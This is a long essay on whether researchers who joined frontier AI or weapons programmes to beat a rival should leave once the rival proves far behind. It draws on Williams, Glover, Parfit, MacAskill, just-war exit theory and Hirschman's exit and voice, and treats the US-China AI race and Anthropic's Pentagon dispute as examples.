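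Chinese readers notice this kind of writing. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's defense work and its limits on military use as parts of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks the talks will go best if the United States has a large advantage. Anthropic may be right about bargaining power, but its position also gives the Chinese participants a reason to suspect that safety is a pretext for keeping China behind.

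### What if nobody can control it?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the "entente" strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China. Amodei used the term in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, for a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in AI, use it for military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperated. Tegmark thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race would lose control along with everyone else. He would rather have each country stop its own companies from building systems they can't control, and develop more limited AI tools instead.

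Amodei answers that loss of control is a real risk but not inevitable, or even probable from theory alone, and that researchers can reduce it if they have time. Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty would collapse at the worst moment, because if a lead of a few months could bring permanent dominance, each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to.

The case for a democratic lead is weaker if racing makes the leader less careful. Suppose a Chinese developer would have a 30% chance of losing control of its first superintelligence, and an American developer 20%. An American victory would then lower this risk by ten percentage points. If rushing to win raises the American risk to 30%, the safety benefit disappears. The Americans would still have a political reason to want to win, but it would apply only in the 70% of cases where somebody remains in control. A researcher who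 joined for safety rather than politics would no longer have a reason to help them win.

Tegmark's criticism is the most serious for a safety researcher, because it doesn't depend on how far behind China is. But it is a better argument for an agreement to stop than for stopping alone. If the Americans stopped and China didn't, the risk in this example would be the full 30%.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

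Anthropic wants elected governments to shape the rules for AI because they answer to their people and so face checks on how they use technology, though the company was in court against one in 2026.

In his January essay, Amodei ranks the dangers of AI-enabled tyranny by source, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second. He also lists AI companies, which he says is awkward for someone in his position. He argues that democracies should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* treats this rule as his central thesis. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether.

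The dispute began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

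The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. According to the company claim, careful people should work at the frontier so that they can influence how powerful AI behaves and what people use it for, but the government treated that influence as a reason not to trust the company.

A defender of the democratic-lead argument can point out that Anthropic was able to refuse, sue the government and win one of its two cases, and that no Chinese company could expect to do the same. This real difference between the two systems supports preferring an American lead to a Chinese one, but it does not show that an American lead would be safe. A researcher who helps build the technology has to rely on courts and elections to limit its use, and both work more slowly than AI is advancing.

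### How large a lead would be enough?

The texts differ in what they want from a lead, and only some mention slowing down.

| Text | Lead it hopes for | What the lead is for | When to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2024 | No figure | Letting democracies shape AI | Not among his four recommended steps |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | About two years | Room for safety work, then a deal with China | At critical moments, perhaps by six months |
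| Amodei, January 2026 | A delay of a few years for autocracies | More careful development, while still winning comfortably | A "slight moderation", with no figure |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months by 2028, and growing | Setting rules, national security, bargaining with China | No point named |
| Amodei, June 2026 | No figure | A coalition that other countries want to join | When a model fails mandatory tests, whatever the lead |

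Aschenbrenner comes closest to saying how much of a lead he would give up to slow down. He would be willing to give up perhaps six months of a two-year lead. But he proposes this delay for dangerous moments in the development of superintelligence, and never says that a lead of a certain size is itself a reason to slow down. China is about four to eight months behind, so a six-month delay today could use up the whole lead.

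Two company policies contain conditions for holding back. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if another careful project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The promise does not cover a feared rival that is behind.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Time, the company now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Having a lead is therefore one of the conditions for slowing down, as the democratic-lead argument seems to require. But Time reports no minimum size for the lead, and the company's own leaders decide whether it has one.

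The texts also differ on whether the race ever ends. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. It aims for a lasting lead, so no news about China could show that the goal had been met for good. Aschenbrenner describes an end. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on dangerous uses. A researcher who joined for his reasons could at least tell when the race was over, although Aschenbrenner gives no number of months for that either.

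In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He wanted OpenAI to make clear that it was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and called this a "better red than dead" outlook, so he was prepared, at least on paper, to lose. Amodei's 2026 essays contain no such statement about China. In January he allowed for a slower pace only if the democracies would still comfortably beat the autocracies. His June proposal to block models that fail safety tests doesn't include that condition, but he does not discuss what to do if blocking one would let China take the lead.

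## Does leaving matter if someone else takes the job?

A researcher who decides that the rival no longer justifies the work may still hear that resigning would change nothing, because someone else would take the job. People who stay use this replaceability argument as an excuse, reasoning that the weapon would be built anyway, so they do no extra harm. Others use it to dismiss a resignation as an empty gesture.

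The argument that someone else would take the job is hard to reconcile with the rival-threat justification. Anyone who joined to beat a rival believed that their work would help the program. If the program would have done just as well without them, they did nothing to beat the rival either, so they can't take credit for the program's lead while denying any part in the harm.

A scientist could be right to think that joining a program mattered and that leaving it later would not. In early 1940 only a handful of people in Britain were thinking about an atomic bomb, and losing one of them might have delayed it by months. By late 1944 the Manhattan Project was enormous, and most of its staff mattered much less individually. But people also become harder to replace as they learn a job, so anyone who claims that their joining mattered and their leaving didn't should be able to explain what changed.

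### George the chemist

The best-known example comes from *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), in which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart defends the view that only consequences matter and Bernard Williams attacks it. Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and has poor health, small children and no job. The family is suffering because his wife has to support them all. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

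George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but says the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably push the research along "with greater zeal".

If only consequences count, George should obviously accept, because his family gains and the research goes more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He also objected that, by this reasoning, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, which leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts.

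Critics reply that by refusing, George would protect his own conscience and leave other people worse off. Williams answered that someone in George's position is reluctant because he judges the work to be wrong, so he doesn't regard his reluctance as a discomfort to weigh against the salary. That judgment may be a reason to refuse whatever the effects, but it doesn't show that refusing would do any good.

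George also knows far more than a real scientist would. The older chemist can tell him who else would get the job and how that person would behave. People at Los Alamos or in an AI company can usually only guess, and their information may come from a manager who wants them to stay.

### Glover on "someone else will"

In a 1975 article, also published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the weapons chemist's excuse that someone else would take the job if he refused it. Glover noted that this would equally excuse a hired killer, since someone can always be found to do such work. But he thought the excuse was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their results, as he was inclined to do.

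Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, because a fair version of the question has to specify that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If everyone in that position accepted, the result would be the same as if they had refused.

Glover had more success with arguments about side effects. A chemist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful work, while the other applicants may not care how useful their work is. If he joins, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he slightly strengthens the opposition to weapons research and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, whereas an applicant who fails to get the job will probably only complain about the shortage of posts.

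Someone might instead take the job and work as slowly as possible without getting fired. Glover thought this more harmful than it looks, because years of deceiving one's colleagues are hard to keep separate from the rest of one's life.

He admitted that side effects don't always settle the matter. If the chemist is unknown, has a large family and can find no other work, refusing may cause great hardship and influence nobody. The argument from side effects therefore applies better to a senior AI researcher with a public reputation and several job offers than to George.

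Glover also objected to counting small effects as zero. He imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but the villagers all go hungry. Glover held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

Slowing a research program is a matter of degree, so a delay of an hour counts for something even if nobody can detect it. But one person's departure will very rarely change whether a side finishes before its rival, because that outcome is all or nothing.

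### Parfit's rescuers and murderers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejected the idea that people who act together should each count an equal share of the result. In one of his examples, four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. I could join three others on the platform, or go elsewhere and save ten people by myself. If I go elsewhere, a fifth person will take my place.

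I should go and save the ten other people, because the miners will survive whether or not I help. Joining the miners' rescue only looks better because an equal share among the five of us would credit me with 20 lives.

For a weapons scientist, being replaceable is a reason to leave. If the program would do equally well without them, their work adds nothing to it, and any useful job elsewhere is better. They need another reason to stay, such as having a family to support or knowing that their replacement would do more harm.

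Parfit argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, but both people act wrongly because together they kill him. On this view, a physicist who helped build the bomb could not escape responsibility by pointing to the others.

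It is less clear that this principle applies to George. Unlike a second shooter who also fires, the zealous chemist would do the work only if George turned the job down.

*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses a broader objection by the philosopher Ben Eggleston. He thinks the principle gives moral weight to merely taking part, which is inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares. There is a tension, since an unneeded fifth rescuer seems to get no credit while an unneeded second murderer gets blame.

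Parfit also suggested that even a person who has done the best they can alone should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and whether they could persuade it to act. This suggestion is more useful to someone thinking of resigning. A scientist who would achieve little by resigning alone should find out who else would leave.

### What a resignation costs a program

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives a simple way to measure replaceability. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, she makes a difference of one life a week.

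Suppose an AI researcher produces 100 units of work a year. If she leaves, the program takes two months to replace her with someone who produces 90 units a year. The replacement produces 75 units in the remaining ten months, so the program loses 25 units of work that year. It loses only ten the next year, which means leaving matters most when the race may soon be over.

The result varies a great deal with the assumptions.

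| Case | Time to replace each person | Replacement's annual rate | Program's loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 months | 90 | 25 |
| Many people have the skill | 2 weeks | 98 | about 6 |
| Few people have the skill | 6 months | 60 | 70 |
| One colleague leaves with her | 2 months | 90 | 50 |
| Ten specialists leave together | 8 months | 90 | 700 |

The program might lose 250 units in total if ten people left years apart. If they all left together, nobody would remain who could choose and train their successors, so the program would take longer to replace them.

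In a program with 1,000 such researchers, a loss of 25 units is about two hours' progress, while in a group of 50, a loss of 70 units is about five days' progress. A frontier company may have few people who know how to manage its largest training runs, and losing one of them could delay everyone else for longer than these averages suggest.

The program's loss also differs from the effect on AI development as a whole. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticizes the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement because the replacement also leaves a job that someone else must fill. If the replacement comes from another AI company, that company bears part of the loss. If the researcher goes to a competitor, the competitor gains most of what her old employer lost.

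In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization that had promoted the replaceability argument, warned readers against relying on it too much. The organization noted that people who fit a job well are probably not very replaceable, and suggested that applicants ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A researcher could ask the same question before leaving, although the employer has an obvious reason to flatter them.

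### Leaving quietly and leaving in public

Rotblat's departure did not visibly slow work on the atomic bomb. He had been measuring gamma rays in a group that continued without him, and the first test was less than seven months later.

His colleagues could still have learned from his departure that someone who knew about the German program thought the reason for the work no longer held. The cover story about his wife prevented this.

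AI researchers can usually say why they are leaving, and several have. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week of each other in February 2026. On September 9, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. He thought that neither the company nor its competitors were acting responsibly (Associated Press, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development*, 2026).

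Others had left with similar warnings. But this time, key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Glover had this kind of effect on colleagues in mind, and Rotblat's cover story had prevented it at Los Alamos.

*AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's resignation and that the heads of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown. The timing doesn't show that Coxon caused those calls, and the companies didn't visibly slow down. The same newsletter covered OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, and METR's October assessment found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up. So far, the resignation seems to have affected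 public discussion more than the companies' actions.

Even a small chance of changing policy could matter more than the lost work. Parfit argued that nuclear engineers should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, because the size of the harm makes up for the small probability. Suppose a public resignation has one chance in 1,000 of leading to a six-month delay. The expected delay is then more than four hours, about twice the delay from lost work in the 1,000-person program. These odds are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real ones. A resignation could also backfire if the company's remaining staff united in defense of the program.

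The reason for a resignation determines what colleagues can learn from it. Coxon's resignation was a warning about extinction and the companies' conduct, and it gave nobody a reason to revise their estimate of China. A researcher who left because of a good internal assessment of Chinese companies would tell colleagues more about the rival, even without revealing the details.

A resignation meant as a warning will be less convincing if the person goes straight to a better-paid job at a competitor. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI lost their skills, but they kept developing AI, and the number of frontier companies went up. Staff turnover figures would therefore show little about whether departures slow AI unless they also recorded where people went.

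### Would the replacement care less?

Some researchers say they stay because someone less careful would replace them. In the staffing example, suppose the researcher spends 20 of her 100 units on safety and the rest on making models more capable. Her replacement would spend only five of his 90 units on safety. In the first year after she leaves, the program loses about 16 units of safety work and nine of capability work. From the second year, it does 15 units less safety work and five units more capability work each year than if she had stayed, so her departure has made it faster and less safe.

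If the replacement also spent 20 units a year on safety, the program would lose no safety work after the first year, and its capability work would fall by ten units. The argument for staying depends on how much the replacement would care about safety, which she may have no way of knowing.

MacAskill gives examples in which a scrupulous person does better than the likely replacement. An engineer who worries about the climate might find ways to reduce a petrochemical company's emissions. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

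Schindler controlled what his factories did, and the people he saved could be counted. Rotblat's job gave him no such control, since a careful experimenter would get the same gamma-ray measurements whatever he thought about the bomb. A researcher who makes an AI model better at everything is in much the same position as Rotblat. A researcher who decides which dangers to test for, or whether a model is ready for release, has more opportunity to act on their concerns.

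George and Schindler also do good partly by doing the harmful part of their jobs badly. An AI researcher who does excellent capabilities work speeds the program up, and has to achieve enough on safety to make up for it.

The claim that someone worse will replace a person who leaves may be weakest at the companies whose staff most often make it. A company that recruits people who worry about safety will probably replace one of them with another. But if careful people kept leaving, others like them might stop applying. Glover described similar spirals, in which each person who gives up on something, such as a political party or a currency, makes others more likely to do the same. So the argument is a better reason to worry about a mass departure than about a single one, although a mass departure would also slow the program more.

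A researcher who claims influence should be able to name decisions that would have gone differently without them, such as delaying a release or abandoning a project, and find a colleague who agrees. Someone who had persuaded Anthropic to pay for its filter against biological weapons would have a strong case. Being invited to meetings is much weaker evidence. The researcher should also count the times they objected and lost.

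Managers have little reason to fear losing someone they can replace in two weeks. That person may still have some influence because of their post, but they can't get much by threatening to resign.

The company may also influence the researcher. MacAskill warns that people who enter a lucrative profession for altruistic reasons can gradually adopt their colleagues' values. His remedy is to announce one's intentions widely, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. Researchers could do this by telling someone outside the company what they hope to change and by when. If they have changed nothing by then, a less careful replacement would have done no worse on safety, so the prospect of being replaced by one is no longer a reason to stay.

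## Is there a duty to leave once the rival proves to be far behind?

Suppose that Ines, an engineer, joined a program whose product could kill a great many people only because she feared that a rival would finish first. When the program is a year from finishing, she reads a reliable report on the rival. Three versions of her case differ only in what she learns. In the first, the rival never started. In the second, it is two years behind and trying to catch up. In the third, it is eight months behind, and the estimate changes every quarter.

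She could stop, decide again from the beginning, stay and work for different terms, or carry on as before, and there is a serious argument for each.

### Stopping because the justification has gone

Unlike most jobs, work that might kill thousands of people needs a special justification, and Ines's only one was the need to beat the rival. Now that the rival has proved to be far behind, nothing justifies her work, so she must stop. This is true even if her leaving won't slow the program, just as a thief should stop stealing even if there will be just as many thefts.

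On one view in just war theory, only certain aims, such as defense against an attack, can justify a war, and an army that has achieved them must stop fighting. A war to stimulate the world economy would be wrong however large the benefit. In the same way, a good salary or an interesting problem can't justify Ines's work in place of the rival, however much she values it. Her designs will also outlast the danger that prompted them, and she can't know who will use them in thirty years.

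Ines need not leave immediately. Mollendorf, in *Jus ex Bello*, argues that an army that ought to withdraw should do so in a way that limits casualties and spares vital infrastructure and the institutions that keep order. By the same reasoning, Ines could take a month to hand over her safety checks, but a year would be hard to justify.

The doubtful premise is that nothing except the rival could justify her work. That may have been true when she joined and false now.

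### Deciding again

Mollendorf holds that whether it was right to start a war doesn't settle whether to continue it. In his example, even if the invasion of Iraq was unjust, the troops might a few years later have been preventing the complete collapse of the Iraqi state, which could justify keeping them there. By the same reasoning, once Ines learns that the rival is far behind, her original permission to work on the program no longer holds, and she has to decide as if someone were offering her the job today.

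In *War Exit*, Fabre (2014) agrees that starting and stopping are separate questions, and sets a strict test for reasons to continue. She imagines a country fighting to expel an invader that finds it can recover only 90% of its territory. In her view, it may fight on if recovering that much would have justified starting a war. If it could recover only a very small part, it should normally stop. By this standard, Ines may stay only for reasons that would have justified joining.

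Fabre also rejects the familiar argument that a war should continue so that its dead will not have died in vain, which is close to what Sakharov felt about his country's sacrifices. Fabre replies that this wish cannot justify killing people by itself, because killing them does nothing to protect the dead, and that otherwise the war's original aim provides all the justification.

On the other argument, past losses should not count in deciding whether to continue. Suppose a war is worth at most 15,000 deaths. After 10,000 people have died for almost nothing, the generals expect to win with another 8,000 deaths. They might say that 8,000 is well below the limit. Fabre objects that the total would be 18,000, and that leaders who could restart the count after every failure would have no real limit.

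An economist would answer that only future losses matter, and that may be right after a single honest miscalculation. Fabre's objection is more convincing when the miscalculations repeat. A researcher who tells herself every January that she will stay for just one more year starts counting the losses from zero each time.

Both philosophers are writing about governments. A government can end a war, but Ines can end only her own part in the program, so a forecast of disaster gives her less reason to stay than it would give a government to keep fighting.

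If Ines decides again and finds no other reason good enough to stay, she will leave, as the argument for stopping also requires. The two sides disagree about which reasons may count. Those who think she must stop deny that wanting to make her employer more careful could ever justify building the weapon, while those who tell her to decide again would ask how much more careful she could make it.

### Changing the work or its terms

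When a rival proves to be far behind, the program no longer needs to hurry, though there may still be reason to have it. If the program has been skipping tests to save time, Ines now has good grounds to object. She could press for longer tests or, as the Franck committee did, oppose using the weapon against a country that doesn't have one.

The case for staying to do this holds only if the program will continue without Ines, she has some influence over it, and people who helped to create a danger have a duty to do more than leave. Mollendorf argues that an army with a just cause but no prospect of achieving it must withdraw, but must also limit the injustice it cannot prevent. A retreat that ignores this second duty may be wrong even though the army is right to retreat. Ines may likewise have a duty to make what she helped to build less dangerous before she goes.

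An engineer with no say over tests or releases can change few of the terms of their work, and will soon have to choose between staying and leaving.

### Carrying on as before

A soldier who joined the army during an invasion need not resign when the invader retreats. The enemy may return, and no country can rebuild an army in a month. Ines's program may also have become part of her country's defense. Military planners and allies now rely on it, and closing it might tempt the rival to try again. The estimate that the rival is far behind can also be wrong, as the CIA's estimate of the Soviet bomb program was in 1949.

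This is a good argument for a country to keep some kind of program. It justifies Ines staying only if she would have joined a standing defense program with no urgent threat, and she joined only because of the rival. If she has since become willing to work in such a program, she has made a new decision to take part. Otherwise, the argument would justify her staying in any program that lasted long enough for other people to depend on it, and programs last partly because people like her stay.

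### Where the answers differ

| Answer | The rival never started | It is two years behind and trying | It is eight months behind and the estimate keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Leave | Leave, if two years is a large enough lead | Stay for now |
| Decide again | Leave, unless other reasons would have justified joining | Weigh the smaller threat with any other reasons | Stay for now and review |
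| Change the terms | Oppose finishing or using the weapon | Ask to spend part of the lead on safety | Ask only for short delays |
| Carry on | Stay | Stay | Stay |

When the rival never started a program, people disagree most sharply about whether there is a duty to leave. Staying is hardest to defend in that case, because there was never a threat that could return.

The claim that Ines must stop is harder to defend if the rival is two years behind. The rival could still have the weapon in three years, so her justification is weaker but not gone, and those who say she must stop have to say how large a lead is enough. Changing the terms is most useful in this case, because a three-month delay for extra tests would use up an eighth of the program's lead. With a lead of only eight months, the same delay would be much riskier.

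Deciding again is the best of the four, provided that Ines applies Fabre's test honestly. She should then leave if the rival was her only reason for taking part, but she can still consider whether other reasons justify staying.

### How sure must she be?

Ines needs to know only whether the rival's chance of success has fallen below the break-even point, not whether the rival will fail.

The burden of proof matters when the evidence doesn't settle whether the rival's chance is above or below the break-even chance. Suppose the break-even chance is 10%. If well-informed people put the rival's chance between 1% and 3%, it makes no difference who has the burden. If they put it between 5% and 15%, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden loses.

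There is some case for placing the burden of proof on leaving, since Ines made a reasonable decision to join, estimates are often wrong, and she may not be able to come back. But the work is harmful in itself, and she was permitted to do it only as an exception. The people who know most about the rival are often her managers, who want her to stay. And if she stays because of what would happen if she left, she is relying on a forecast. Mollendorf thinks the extra uncertainty of such forecasts should lower anyone's confidence in them when they are used to justify continuing a war. He cites a 2007 poll in which 65–70% of Iraqis said the American troop increase had made security worse, which suggests that the army may have been adding to the instability it was staying to prevent. Similarly, a weapons program could be the reason its rival keeps trying.

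The burden should therefore shift. Until credible news arrives, Ines can rely on her original decision. Afterwards, staying is what needs proof.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders argues that the fear of leaking information to enemies should not override every call for wider consultation, and that anyone who invokes it should at least have a specific account of the threat, based on active intelligence. The same standard could apply to people who cite the rival as a reason to stay. A report like the one on the Soviet calcium shipments would meet it, but speculation that the rival might find a shortcut would not.

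### If the estimate reverses

Suppose Ines leaves because of a report that the rival never started a program, and a year later inspectors find a hidden laboratory close to success. Like the scientists who joined in 1940, she was mistaken about the rival but made a decision that her evidence justified. If she checked the report with reasonable care, she is not to blame.

Someone who leaves the program could also rejoin it later without contradicting herself. A volunteer firefighter who goes home after a false alarm and returns for a real fire follows the same rule both times. Rotblat was consistent in this sense when he refused to promise that he would never do such work again.

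People who left an arms program because the rival was weak can rejoin without contradicting themselves when the rival grows strong. Those who objected to the weapon itself, as Hans Bethe did to the hydrogen bomb, need a different reason to rejoin.

A scientist who leaves may be unable to return. After the war Rotblat wanted to decide for himself how his work was applied, so he moved into medical physics and spent the rest of his academic career at a medical college and hospital. After a few years in another field, most people would be badly out of date on bomb work. This is a reason to check the evidence carefully before leaving, though a person who stays may also do irreversible harm.

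### Why a single threshold leads to constant switching

Suppose Ines decides to work on the program only while the rival is less than nine months behind, and quarterly estimates put the lag at 8, 10, 7, 11, 8 and 10 months. She would resign, return, resign, return and resign again within 15 months, even though the true lag might not have changed. If the true lag is a steady nine months and the errors are random, each new estimate is as likely to fall above the threshold as below it, so she would switch after half of them, or twice a year on average.

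Economists have studied the same problem in business. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considered a firm that must pay both to open and to close, and whose product sells at a randomly changing price. The firm opens only at a price above its running costs plus interest on the cost of opening, and closes only at a price below its running costs minus interest on the cost of closing. If running costs are 10, opening costs 20, closing costs 10 and the interest rate is 5%, the firm will not open below 11 or close above 9.50. At a price of 10, it stays as it was, whether open or closed. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found that it was significant even when the costs of opening and closing were small. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that real firms also often stay in business for long periods while losing money.

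Ines could likewise leave when the rival's estimated lag exceeds 14 months and return only when it falls below six. With the estimates above, she would never leave or return. If the true lag is nine months and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months, chance alone would produce an estimate above 14 months about once in 40 years.

It also matters how long a change is likely to last. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave a market when changes in conditions tend to persist. Ines should therefore respond faster to a rival closing its laboratories than to a disappointing test score.

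The comparison is limited because a firm that waits bears its own losses, while Ines puts other people at risk for as long as she stays. Moving house or giving up company stock would make leaving expensive for her, but that expense doesn't make her work any safer, so she should be willing to leave sooner than she would if only her own interests counted.

### Commitments made in advance

Before she joins, Ines could write down that she will leave if two estimates in a row put the rival more than 14 months behind. She could also commit to reviewing whether to stay every March and September, and to telling a former colleague outside the program what she decides each time.

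The stated lead makes it harder for her to move the threshold when the news is inconvenient. Fixed dates keep her from reacting to every headline or putting the question off. The colleague can notice if she quietly changes the rules. In a secret program she might be able to say only that she had done the review, but that is still better than answering to nobody.

AI companies have made promises of this kind about their own models. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends them partly because people can adopt them without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent, as long as they agree that certain precautions would be necessary if certain situations arose. Similarly, two researchers who disagree about China could make the same promise about when to leave.

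Such a promise can still fail. A lag in months doesn't measure the rival's intentions, so Ines may have a good reason to revise her rule, and she should do that at the scheduled review. Her employer could also stop sharing estimates, so that the condition for leaving is never met. She needs a rule for that too, such as leaving if she can't get a credible estimate at two reviews in a row.

Researchers could also commit themselves jointly. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier company in the world sign it. The proposal leaves both numbers open and begins with a survey to find out whether any version would attract signatures. Because the pledge takes effect only if the rival's researchers sign too, it avoids the objection that stopping gives the rival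 the lead. But it may never take effect, since Chinese researchers might not be free to sign or to keep their word.

### Leaving or protesting from inside

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organization that is getting worse. Members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). He worried that exit could weaken voice. If the parents most likely to complain about a public school move their children to private ones, officials may be glad to get fewer complaints. Managers at an AI company might feel the same when their most worried researchers resign.

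A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* points out that employees who resign give up all their bargaining power with the employer. A credible threat to leave can therefore achieve more than leaving, but it stays credible only if people sometimes carry it out.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article on Hirschman's ideas, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members who can leave easily and to those who can't leave at all, but less to those in between. Many AI researchers may be in that middle group. They are free to leave, but some would lose unvested stock, so a few of the unhappiest may leave while the others keep quiet.

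Employees who stay don't always keep quiet. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a call for the ability to control the pace of frontier development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Employees have resigned in protest a few at a time. The endorsements may mean that the employees persuaded their employers, or that they mostly asked for what their employers already wanted. It will be easier to tell which when slowing down would hurt one of the companies.

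Some people leave and also speak out. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he asked researchers still at AI companies whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", according to Fortune (2026).

Anyone who chooses voice risks staying indefinitely in the hope of being heard. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States was becoming more deeply involved in the Vietnam War. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) calls this danger the "effectiveness" trap. Officials with doubts kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence for the next, and another issue always followed. They did not resign because leaving would end whatever influence they had.

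Those who did speak up could end up ineffective. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, became the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. His colleagues asked for his objections from time to time, but the escalation continued. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that his colleagues felt they had given him a fair hearing. Other doubters spent their days soothing the war's critics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

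Thomson acknowledged that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. People who stay because they hope to have influence are sometimes right, which makes it hard for them to recognize when they are in a trap. Hirschman, who discussed Thomson's article in his book, saw that leaving can also become harder as an organization gets worse, because the people who object feel more and more needed.

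Ines can set a limit on voice, just as she can on the rival's lag. If the rival is two years behind, she might ask for a three-month delay for safety tests, which would still leave a lead of 21 months. If her managers refuse at two reviews in a row, she will know that news of the rival's lag doesn't slow the program and that she can't change this. She can then no longer cite her influence over the program's pace as a reason to stay.
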